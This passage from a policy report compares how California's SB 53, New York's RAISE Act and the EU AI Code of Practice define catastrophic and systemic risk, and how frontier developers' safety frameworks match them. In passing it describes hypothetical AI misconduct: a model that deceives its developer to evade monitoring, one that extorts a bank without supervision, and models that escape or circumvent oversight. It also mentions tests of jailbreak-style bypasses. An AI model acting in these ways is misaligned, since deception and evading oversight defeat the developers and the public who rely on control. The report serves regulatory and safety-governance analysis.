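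The duty to report an incident depends more on the outcome. Of these state laws, only California's was in force in July. In AGORA's text, three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. On the natural reading, an intrusion that hurt nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage would have to be reported only if it were of the fourth kind. That kind requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

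The EU definition sets no numerical threshold for harm, and the intrusion is clearly relevant to cyber offence. It may also be relevant to loss of control, depending on whether OpenAI could still direct and stop the agents. When signatories identify risks, they must consider incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, so other providers also have reason to study the intrusion.

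Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider whose unreleased model broke into another company might therefore argue that the Act did not yet apply. That argument would help a signatory like OpenAI less, because signatories agree to assess and mitigate risk throughout a model's life, including development before release.

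### Why neither definition contains the other

A developer that treats catastrophic risk as a subset of systemic risk could miss some risks that the state laws name, even though the EU definition covers more of the six scenarios.

Autonomous crime is the clearest example of a difference between the state definition and the EU's four specified risks. Suppose a user tells a model to raise money and leaves it alone for a month. The model buys confidential records from a bank's former employee and extorts $1.2 billion from the bank by threatening to publish them. The state definition should cover this because it is extortion without meaningful human oversight and the loss is large enough. It fits none of the EU's four specified risks well, because the model hacked nothing and did not target a large population, and the user could have stopped it at any time.

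An EU provider might still identify this risk under public security or economic security, and the Code lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies to consider. But a provider that focused on the four specified risks could easily overlook it, whereas the state laws list extortion by name.

The state laws also cover harm that does not affect the EU market. Neither SB 53 nor the New York State Senate text limits where the victims may be. If a model could, without supervision, attack a control system installed only in American water plants and poison thousands of people, the state definition covers that risk. The EU definition might not, although a model capable of such an attack could probably also attack something in Europe.

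The definitions of systemic risk and catastrophic risk overlap most on weapons of mass destruction, models that escape control and could do enormous harm, and large cyberattacks that models carry out alone. One set of tests for these risks can supply evidence for both regimes.

### The dispute over broad and numerical definitions

The usual objection to a broad definition is that nobody can be sure what it requires. CSET describes the AI Act as relatively vague about how providers should implement its requirements, and considers the Code helpful. But the Code resolves this vagueness only for the four specified risks. Providers must also consider subjects as different as non-human welfare and the concentration of power, and a small safety team could take time for them away from necessary tests of whether its model can help make a pathogen.

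Defenders of the EU approach can reply that a provider can consider a risk without testing for it. The provider can rule out many candidate risks because they lack one of the three essential characteristics, and it can match the depth of its work to the danger. Writing a few pages on why a risk is not systemic takes far less work than a laboratory study.

A more serious objection is that providers are free to judge themselves. CSET found that almost no companies had defined acceptable risk, and warned that commercial interests could discourage caution. The Code requires providers to set criteria in advance and justify them, but a lenient provider could still meet that requirement. CSET also regrets that the public will see so little of the result.

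Putting the states' figures into EU law would not solve this problem, because those figures do not limit how much risk a developer may take. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could publish a framework that accepted a fairly high chance of disaster and still meet that requirement, as long as the framework was honest and the developer followed it.

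Critics say the state laws do too little. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes Governor Newsom as saying that California's law "does a little, not enough". It objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk makes this problem worse, because if a framework need not mention cyberattacks that people direct, the developer may make no verifiable commitment about them.

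Supporters of the narrow definition can point out that SB 53 was not meant to cover every harm from AI. Its duties add to those in other laws, and using a model for fraud or hacking is already a crime. A short list also lets developers concentrate on the worst outcomes. A broader bill might not have passed, given the opposition SB 53 faced.

This defence works better for manipulation than for cyberattacks. The US Constitution strongly protects political speech, so a safety law that regulated persuasion would face legal difficulties. But releasing a nerve agent is already a crime too, and the state laws still cover a model's help with that. It is hard to see a principle that would cover help with a chemical attack but not the same quality of help with a $2 billion cyberattack.

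The states' numerical thresholds also provide less certainty than they may seem to. They are most useful after a disaster, when investigators can count the victims. Suppose tests show that a model raises novices' success rate at one step in making a pathogen from 5% to 15%. That result does not show whether an attack would kill 30 people or 3,000. To find out whether the risk passes the states' threshold, the developer has to construct scenarios and estimate their consequences, which is much the same work that the Code requires.

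## How developers' published frameworks deal with the definitions

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published two safety frameworks, one voluntary and one written to comply with the law. Google DeepMind and Meta have each published one. The six documents differ considerably in how they describe the harm each company wants to prevent.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and its version 3.0 took effect on 24 February. Anthropic published its compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, is also the company's own policy. OpenAI (2026) released its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May.

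Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. Meta released version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April. The same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described it as a more rigorous successor to the company's Frontier AI Framework.

| Document | Models covered | Harm, in the company's terms | Risk areas | Manipulation | Legal role |
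|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Anthropic's models | Catastrophic risk | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research | No threshold | Voluntary |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Anthropic's frontier models | Catastrophic risk, as the subject of SB 53 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); sabotage and loss of control | Yes, in the July 2026 description | SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" |
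| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Highly capable models, with no legal compute test | Severe harm: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | No | Company policy |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Models that SB 53 or the EU's systemic-risk rules cover | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control | Yes, without risk tiers | SB 53 framework and public summary for the EU Code |
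| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Models with "high-impact capabilities" | Severe harm, with no figures | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research and misalignment | Yes, as exploratory | None stated |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Meta's "Frontier AI" | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, with no figures | Chemical and biological; cyber; loss of control | No | None stated in its main sections |

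Smaller and less prominent developers also publish frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from December 2025, lists twelve, including xAI's Risk Management Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI later published a separate document with the same name as Microsoft's.

### OpenAI's two levels of harm

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework aims to prevent "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even 2,000 deaths is about 40 times the states' casualty threshold, and $200 billion is 200 times their damage threshold. Used alone, OpenAI's definition could leave out a pathogen release that would kill 300 people, which SB 53 plainly covers.

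OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework addresses the gap by setting its own, lower threshold for catastrophic risk. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. It also states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. It does not repeat or revise the figures in the Preparedness Framework, which is older but which OpenAI still called the foundation of its approach in May.

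The lower figures probably have a limited effect on OpenAI's tests, because its risk tiers describe what a model can do, not how many people would die. A model reaches the second of three tiers for CBRN risks if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That is true whether the attack would kill 60 people or 6,000. The definition matters more earlier, when staff decide which scenarios to study.

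OpenAI's paraphrase of the state definition leaves out serious injuries, as the California committee's summary did. The rest of the document mostly corrects this. OpenAI says in the introduction that "systemic" risk means both catastrophic risk under the California act and systemic risk under the AI Act, which incorporates the full legal definitions. The figures also follow the word "including", so they are examples of severe harm rather than its limit.

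OpenAI also defines the models by referring to the two laws instead of copying their compute figures. It applies its process to covered models it has released and "in some cases" to internal use, where the concern is a model that circumvents oversight. This scope fits SB 53's requirement on internal use fairly closely. It is narrower than the EU Code's commitment to manage risk throughout a model's life, although OpenAI also says its assessments may take place during development.

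The document also shows that the "frontier developer" and the "provider" can be different companies in one group. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk there. OpenAI presents the document as meeting "various frontier AI laws" and gives California and the EU as its two examples, but does not mention New York.

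### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic explained why it has two documents. The Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe what the company considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53.

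As written, the voluntary policy could not meet SB 53. Anthropic says the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development. None covers cyberattacks or nuclear and radiological weapons, which SB 53's definition includes. The compliance framework covers these risks and has its own tiers for assessing a model's capabilities in these areas.

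The compliance framework's scope appears to have grown since December 2025. Anthropic originally described it as covering cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control, and had added harmful manipulation to the description by 23 July 2026. The EU Code requires companies to assess manipulation and California does not, so the most likely explanation is that Anthropic now uses the document for the EU as well, though it names only SB 53 and refers to the rest as "other regulatory requirements".

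Anthropic does not mention New York in that description either. It would have little reason to change its definition of harm to comply with New York law, but it may need to add detail on each required topic before January 2027.

In June, Anthropic (2026) also published the Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for legislation rather than a safety framework. It recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's but proposes different criteria for which developers are covered. A developer would need a model above 10^25 FLOP and either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development.

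The spending test would cover the well-funded laboratories that SB 53's revenue test misses. Counting only AI revenue would also stop a large retailer's grocery sales from helping to make it a covered developer. Anthropic evidently accepts California's threshold for harm and disagrees more with its thresholds for models and companies.

### Frameworks without harm figures

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of "severe" harm. The company does not specify how many deaths or how much damage counts as severe. An earlier version gave a figure for cyberattacks, a tenfold cut in their cost. In version 3.1, the test is only whether the model provides enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

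The new version also introduces "tracked" capability levels for risks that are significant but not severe. For CBRN weapons, a model reaches the tracked level if it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to create a material risk of an attack with significant harm. This level may be meant to cover attacks that would kill dozens of people rather than thousands, though Google DeepMind doesn't say so. The framework has no tracked level for cyberattacks, so if "severe" means well above $1 billion in damage, a model that could carry out a cyberattack causing $1.5 billion in damage might fall below every threshold in the framework and still pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

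Google DeepMind combines language from California law and the EU AI Act in its definition of a frontier model, without naming either law. It defines frontier models as trained on a large data set, displaying generality and able to perform many distinctive tasks, which resembles California's definition of a foundation model. The definition also includes "high-impact capabilities", a phrase from the AI Act. But Google DeepMind compares a model's general capabilities with those of other Google models, while the AI Act compares them with those of the most advanced models from any developer.

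Suppose Google trained a mid-sized model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP when its best model was far more capable. The AI Act would presume that the smaller model had systemic risk, but it might not count as a frontier model under Google DeepMind's definition. The company says it may check models behind the frontier for a material increase in capability, which reduces this gap but does not remove it.

Meta starts from outcomes instead of capabilities. It includes a risk only if there is a plausible route to the outcome, the effects would be catastrophic, nobody could achieve the outcome today without general-purpose AI, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The state laws have no equivalent of the last condition. A single incident that gradually caused $2 billion in damage, which the company could partly remedy, might fail Meta's test but meet California's. Meta says other safety processes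 deal with such harms.

In other respects Meta's definition is wider than the law. "Significant financial loss" could be much less than $1 billion and could include lost sales, which may not count as property damage under SB 53. Examples include stealing a company's critical intellectual property or holding it to ransom. The definition also covers fraud and extortion in which AI automates the selection, grooming and deception of many victims. A developer using Meta's approach would not have to decide whether a scam with 600,000 victims is a single incident.

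Neither company breaks the law merely by leaving out the figures, because SB 53's definition applies whether or not a framework repeats it. However, an outsider cannot tell from the words "severe" and "large-scale" whether either company looks for all the risks the law requires it to consider.

### How much the model must contribute

Under the state laws, a developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm. OpenAI's definition uses the same wording. Meta asks whether its model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and its highest rating depends partly on whether the model would "uniquely enable" one. Google DeepMind also uses "substantially" when it explains why a model below its thresholds poses an acceptable risk.

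In ordinary usage, a substantial contribution is larger than a material one, and New York's legislators dropped a "substantial factor" test from their law. A framework that keeps a similar test could therefore exclude cases that the current law includes, such as a model that solves one necessary but fairly small step in making a weapon. The difference may not matter much if the company's staff interpret "substantial" broadly.

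The companies agree more closely on what to compare their models with. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. For misuse, Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, and Meta asks what people could do without general-purpose AI. These baselines fit the state definition's exclusion for public information.

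But Google DeepMind does consider rival models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. SB 53 does not forbid this, but the same argument would not work for the public-information exclusion, so a careful framework would decide whether the exclusion applies separately from whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

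### Manipulation, nuclear weapons and autonomous crime

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both signed the EU Code and, as expected, both include harmful manipulation in their frameworks, but neither covers it in much detail. Google DeepMind has one exploratory level, for a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI's section on risk tiers has a heading for manipulation but no tiers under it. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of its other three risks before release, but says monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with influence campaigns.

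This approach makes some sense because a model can write a persuasive political message for a legitimate campaign or for a foreign intelligence service, and a test before release cannot easily distinguish the two. Monitoring can at least reveal a network of accounts that work together. However, the Code calls for signatories to assess manipulation risk for every model, so OpenAI needs a way to judge that risk before anyone has used the model.

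Meta's three risk areas do not include manipulation. Meta has not signed the Code, so the omission breaches no commitment, but the company may still have to justify it to the Commission or show that it manages the risk elsewhere.

Developers' frameworks give nuclear and radiological weapons much less attention than biological ones. OpenAI includes them among its risks but says that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. It explains that nuclear weapons require classified knowledge and scarce materials, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. Meta covers only chemical and biological weapons. The state definition treats all four kinds alike, so a developer that thinks nuclear risk is remote would do better to explain why, as OpenAI does, than to leave the risk out.

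OpenAI places autonomous crime under loss of control, where it lists the same four crimes as the state laws. But its tiers for that risk measure a model's general autonomy and its ability to deceive people or avoid monitoring, not whether it could commit a billion-dollar theft. Google DeepMind has no list of crimes. Its nearest equivalent is a tracked level for models that might evade basic oversight and undermine human control.

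### What outside comparisons have found

METR compared the twelve policies on its list by identifying their common elements, with references to the EU Code and SB 53. The comparison is useful for the history of these policies but is out of date for the current texts. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's and the earlier Meta framework. The companies replaced all three within about four months. The comparison also covers the voluntary policies of Anthropic and OpenAI but not their compliance documents, so a gap it shows does not necessarily mean that a company is failing to comply.

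The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard that the advocacy group Future of Life Institute published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. But it also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. It credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to third-party audits.

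The texts support much of this criticism. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", yet the published descriptions contain no scores. It says only that it "may" seek outside experts' views. Google DeepMind leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function", without naming an office or a person. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in an online newsletter, considers the new version an improvement but calls its governance section thin and notes how much the framework relies on internal judgment.

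Meta is clearer about both its numerical thresholds and who makes decisions. Its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a release. In one cyber test, a model gets ten attempts at each simple hacking challenge. If its success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and runs harder tests.

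Numerical standards make a framework easier to check, but they can still be lenient. Meta illustrates its standard for releasing a more dangerous model with a biological safety test. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of bypassing its safeguards. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of those bypass attempts. Meta may raise the figures for riskier releases. Outsiders can examine and dispute this standard, which they cannot do when a company promises only that risks will be "acceptable".

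### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The group alleged that OpenAI had then failed to keep its safety commitments.

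The watchdog's complaint relied more on the company's own risk categories than on the legal definition of catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer can violate SB 53 by failing to follow its framework, even if nobody is hurt and no model comes close to causing 50 casualties. The wording of a company's thresholds can therefore matter more in a dispute than the figures in the statute. The watchdog's allegation does not establish that the company violated the law.

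OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework could affect similar complaints. OpenAI now identifies it as its framework under SB 53, so a commitment that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce. But OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs releases, and a court might have to decide whether that reference makes the appendix part of the SB 53 framework.

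### What the published texts cannot show

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its EU Safety and Security Framework. The full version, which goes to the AI Office, may contain the manipulation tiers that the summary lacks. Anthropic and Google have also signed the Code, and their submissions may differ from what they publish. Comparing public documents can therefore show what a company leaves out of its published framework, but not whether it leaves the same material out of its submission to the regulator.

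Some developers deliberately leave details out of their published frameworks. Meta withholds the detailed steps in its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security. OpenAI handles safety incidents under a separate internal plan, whose definitions are broader than the law's, and then checks whether an incident meets the legal test for reporting. Only someone who can see the plan and the incident records can tell whether OpenAI applies that test correctly.

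A framework also cannot show what happens when a release date is close and the test results are ambiguous. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. Checking how consistently it does so would require each model's test results, internal advice and final decision. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. They say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

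## Writing one framework that meets every definition

A company that writes one framework for all these laws has to cover every harm they name without promising more than it can deliver. Suppose a company has developed Models A, B and C and offers all three in California, New York and the EU. It has signed the Code of Practice and had revenue of $620 million in the preceding calendar year. Models B and C bring it under the EU's systemic-risk rules, and Model C also makes it a large frontier developer in both states.

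### The order of work

The company can draft its framework in six steps:

1. List every model, its training compute, the laws that cover it, and the legal entity that owes the duties.
2. Fix the definitions of harm, preferably by referring to the laws instead of paraphrasing them.
3. Set capability thresholds for each risk.
4. Attach to each threshold the tests that show whether a model has reached it, the safeguards that must follow, and the person who decides.
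5. Add a table that links each legal requirement to a clause.
6. Test the draft on hard cases, and go back to the step that caused each failure.

A safety team that starts with the thresholds will tend to write down the tests it already runs. It may find out late that nobody has tested for unsupervised extortion, for example.

The first step excludes Model A from the safety framework, but the model still needs its own EU documents. According to the European Commission, the Code's transparency and copyright chapters are meant for all providers of general-purpose models, and only the safety chapter is limited to the most advanced models.

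Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory must approve its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. A company that notifies the Commission before training begins may therefore need to finish its framework months before the model is ready.

Drafters can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is free for anyone to copy. It draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies, and a key shows which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. METR warns that the example may not comply fully with either. The Code also requires a framework to be state of the art, and METR does not consider the example to meet that standard. Some parts are only placeholders, such as the reasons for testing at particular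 points in training.

### Three ways to organise the document

A company can write one definition of harm broad enough for every law, write a common core with a schedule for each law, or keep a separate compliance document alongside a voluntary policy.

| Design | Length | Clarity | Consistency | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad definition | Shortest | Simple for staff, but hides which law requires what | High, with one text to maintain | Widest: work that only the EU requires becomes a promise in the state framework |
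| Common core with schedules | Longer | Readers must combine two parts | Good, if schedules add to the core and never restate it | Narrower: each promise has a stated legal purpose |
| Compliance document beside a voluntary policy | Longest | Each document is clear alone, but outsiders may confuse them | Weakest: the two can drift apart | Narrow for the compliance document, less certain for the policy |

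A single broad definition suits a company that wants to treat all its models alike. Its engineers learn one test, and there is no gap between definitions that could leave a harm uncovered. But the company would also publish, in its California framework, commitments on privacy, discrimination and other subjects that California's law does not require it to cover.

Anthropic says it keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance documents so that the policy can focus on its most central measures rather than expand to meet every legal obligation. A voluntary policy can also include ambitious goals that a lawyer would remove from a compliance document.

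However, keeping a voluntary policy outside the state laws may be hard. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A voluntary policy on biological weapons also fits that definition, whatever its title, so the Attorney General could argue that a company with two such documents has two enforceable frameworks.

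The developer can probably choose which document it publishes to meet the duty, since the act requires only "a" framework. Even then, a company that falsely claims to follow its voluntary policy could breach the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

For the company with Models A, B and C, a core with schedules looks best because the company has no well-known voluntary policy to protect, and Model B falls under the EU rules but not the state laws. Most of the work on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control can go in the core. The EU schedule can add manipulation, and the state schedule crime by an unsupervised model.

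### What a broken promise can cost

California and New York could both penalise the same failure to follow a framework. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, under the State Senate text, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeated one. The combined penalties could therefore reach $2 million for a first failure and $4 million for a repeated one.

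Neither act explains how to count violations. Suppose the company promises to retest Model C every month but runs no tests for a year. If a court treated each missed test as a separate violation and imposed the maximum penalty for each, the company would owe $12 million in California and $34 million in New York, or about 7% of its revenue. This is a worst case, because both acts tie the penalty to the severity of the violation. A promise to retest "when the model's abilities change materially" would have given the company far fewer chances to break it.

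Good faith may not excuse a company that fails to follow its framework. In both California and New York, the exception for good faith and reasonableness covers misleading statements but not this kind of failure. For example, a company that promises outside testing for every release, honestly believing it can hire testers, still breaks its framework if it can't find any.

The act also requires the developer to describe its practices in a document and comply with it, so a sentence such as "we test all models monthly" may be as binding as one that begins "we commit to". A drafter can label some passages as background to make the document clearer, but neither act distinguishes background from commitments.

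A safer approach is to make specific promises and write the exceptions into the framework. A company that promised almost nothing would struggle to describe its methods "in detail" for New York, or to satisfy the Code. If the framework includes a procedure for when the company cannot find a qualified tester, using that procedure is not a breach. The exception must be narrow enough that the company cannot use it whenever testing is inconvenient.

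In the EU, a provider that follows the framework could still be fined, because adhering to the European Commission's Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Whether the states could enforce a chapter on manipulation

Suppose the company publishes a single document, promises in its chapter on harmful manipulation to test every model for political persuasion, and then skips the test. The EU's AI Office could clearly look into this. Whether California or New York could also seek a penalty is unsettled, because neither state's act addresses this directly.

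The company would argue that the chapter is not part of the framework, even though both appear in the same document. The acts define a frontier AI framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, and manipulating voters is not a catastrophic risk under either act. The company could add that the legislatures never meant to punish developers for volunteering more than the law requires.

The Attorney General would argue that the penalty clause, which covers a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", applies to the whole document. If the company published the document under that title, the public would naturally take all of it as the framework. California's instruction to construe its act liberally supports this reading, and counting only some chapters would weaken the public transparency the act aims for.

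The company's argument seems slightly stronger because the definition is explicit. But if content determines what belongs to a framework, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks may belong to one too. A company with both a manipulation chapter and a voluntary policy would find it awkward to rely on content for the chapter but on the title for the policy.

Some manipulation, such as a billion-dollar scam that a model runs without supervision, may fall within the state definition. If the company also uses its persuasion tests to assess that risk, its promise to run them is much more likely to be enforceable.

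The company can reduce the uncertainty by putting manipulation in the EU schedule and stating that the schedule is not part of its state framework. A court would not have to accept that statement, but it would make it hard to claim that the company had misled the public. The company could also give the schedule only to the AI Office, unless publishing a summary is necessary to assess or mitigate the risk. That would limit its exposure further, but outsiders would learn less about how it deals with manipulation.

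### Thresholds that serve both sides

SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds. The thresholds need not be measurable, and the act expressly allows several tiers.

The Code is stricter. Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, based on the model's capabilities, and at least one tier must be beyond what the model can do now. The signatory may use other criteria only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four that every signatory must assess. Harmful manipulation is one of those four, so it needs measurable tiers even though it is the hardest of them to measure.

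A tier describes what a model can do, but the signatory also needs acceptance criteria to decide whether the risk is tolerable once safeguards are in place. A model may reach a dangerous tier and still be acceptable if its safeguards work well enough. The decision must include a safety margin for mistakes, such as tests that fail to draw out the model's full ability or safeguards that users learn to bypass. CSET points out that setting the criteria in advance stops a provider from adjusting its tolerance when a release decision is near.

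Tiers that meet Measure 4.1 will normally be precise enough for SB 53, but the reverse is not true. However, even precise tiers for the Code's four risks may leave out theft or extortion.

Both examples below start with the smallest harm the laws cover and work back to the ability a model would need to contribute to it.

#### A biological example

An attack meets the states' casualty figure if it kills or seriously injures at least 51 people. A threshold designed around a pandemic would be too high, because a known agent released in one building could harm that many. The company should therefore ask which steps in such an attack novices normally fail at, and whether its model helps with any of them.

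A model can greatly increase a novice's chance of carrying out an attack by helping with only one step. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a novice's chances of completing them are 5%, 30%, 50% and 50%. If the chances are independent, the novice completes all four about 0.4% of the time. A model that raises the chance of completing the first step from 5% to 15% raises the overall chance to about 1.1%, three times as high. A threshold that required the model to guide someone through the whole attack would miss this increase.

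The company could set its threshold at a ten-percentage-point rise in novices' success rate at any critical step, measured in a trial with harmless materials. The comparison group should have the internet but no foundation model, because the states' exclusion for public information doesn't cover information available only from foundation models.

The trial also has to be large enough. If one person succeeds in each group of 20, the trial shows no difference, but the true rise could still be well over ten points. If seven people succeed in each group of 140, the true rise is unlikely to be more than about five or six points. The company can build a safety margin into the rule by treating the threshold as reached unless the trial rules out a ten-point rise. A small trial usually can't rule that out, so the company would have to treat the threshold as reached even if the two groups did equally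 well.

To meet the EU test, the threshold needs a second part, because the Code also covers a model that significantly increases the harm an attack could do. That may mean helping a trained scientist rather than a novice, and specialists can assess that ability separately. Neither part of the threshold includes a number of victims, so the same tier covers an attack on 51 people and a much larger one.

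#### A cyber example

In the August 2025 version of its example framework, METR suggested a threshold for cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself. A model reaches this threshold if it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR offers the threshold only as an illustration, but it has the advantage of being measurable.

A 50% success rate may be too high a threshold for the states' $1 billion figure. An attacker often loses very little when an attack fails, so a model can try again elsewhere. Suppose a model attacks 2,000 companies through the same flaw and breaks into one in ten, or about 200. If each loses $6 million in destroyed data and equipment, the total is $1.2 billion. The states' definition could cover this if the attacks count as a single incident, but a model that solved only one challenge in ten would be far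 below METR's threshold.

The company could instead set its threshold at five successes by the model in 50 attempts to take over a realistic test network without human help. To meet the EU test, the threshold should also apply if people with ordinary computer training succeed at least twice as often with the model as without it, because the Code covers attacks that people direct.

More models will reach low thresholds, and strict safeguards at that point would block legitimate biologists and security researchers. The company can instead use two tiers, a lower one that leads to more testing and closer monitoring and a higher one that leads to restricted access. If its best model has already reached both, the Code requires a third tier.

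### Matching California's ten topics to the Code

A regulator or auditor will probably look at the requirement table first. The company's own version would have another column giving the clause that deals with each topic.

| SB 53 topic | Nearest provisions in the Code | What the shared clause must add or check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National and international standards, and best practices | Commitment 1; Measure 7.3 on security standards | Name the standards and explain how the company uses them |
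| 2. Thresholds for catastrophic capabilities | Measures 1.1, 3.2 and 4.1 | Include unsupervised crime |
| 3. Mitigations based on assessments | Measures 1.1, 5.1 and 6.2 | Link each safeguard to a threshold |
| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | Measures 1.2 and 4.2 | Define "extensive" |
| 5. Third-party assessment | Measures 3.5 and 7.4 | Cover outside tests of safeguards as well as of the model |
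| 6. Updating the framework | Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | Explain when a modified model needs a new transparency report |
| 7. Security of unreleased weights | Measures 6.1 and 6.2 | Do not copy the Code's exemption for weaker models |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | Measures 9.1 to 9.3 | Apply both legal definitions and the shortest deadline |
| 9. Internal governance | Measures 1.1 and 8.1 to 8.3 | Name the office that makes each decision |
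| 10. Risk from internal use | Measures 1.2 and 4.2 | Address models that circumvent oversight |

The match is weakest for the first topic, because the Code requires a state-of-the-art framework but not a list of the standards behind it. The seventh topic is the easiest to get wrong, because SB 53 lacks the Code's exemption for models weaker than one anyone can download. If a stronger open-weight model appeared, the company would still have to describe how it protects unreleased versions of Model C.

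Some of the Code's requirements have no counterpart among the ten topics and belong in the EU schedule. The company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It must explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. It must also judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable on its own and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable.

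On the fifth topic, New York's "handles" can require more than California's "approaches". For California, a company might write that it "uses independent experts to test its most capable models". For New York, it should also state who chooses the experts, how long they have, which versions of the model they see, and what happens if they find a serious problem. The more detailed text meets both laws, so the company needs only one.

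The Code can supply some of this detail. According to METR, the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access to a model. For security, the Code says a company must plan for, at minimum, outside attacks by about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

### Specimen clauses

The following example clauses are for the company with Models A, B and C. They show the level of detail to aim for, but a real company would need legal advice and many more clauses. Schedule 1 covers California and New York, and Schedule 2 covers the EU.

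> Clause 1 (models). The Company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the RAISE Act consists of the core and Schedule 1, and applies to Model C. Its EU Safety and Security Framework consists of the core and Schedule 2, and applies to Models B and C. The Company recalculates Model A's training compute before each new round of training.
>
> Clause 2 (harm). "Catastrophic risk" has the meaning given in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. "Systemic risk" has the meaning given in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. In the core, "covered risk" means a catastrophic risk when the Company applies Schedule 1 and a systemic risk when it applies Schedule 2.
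>
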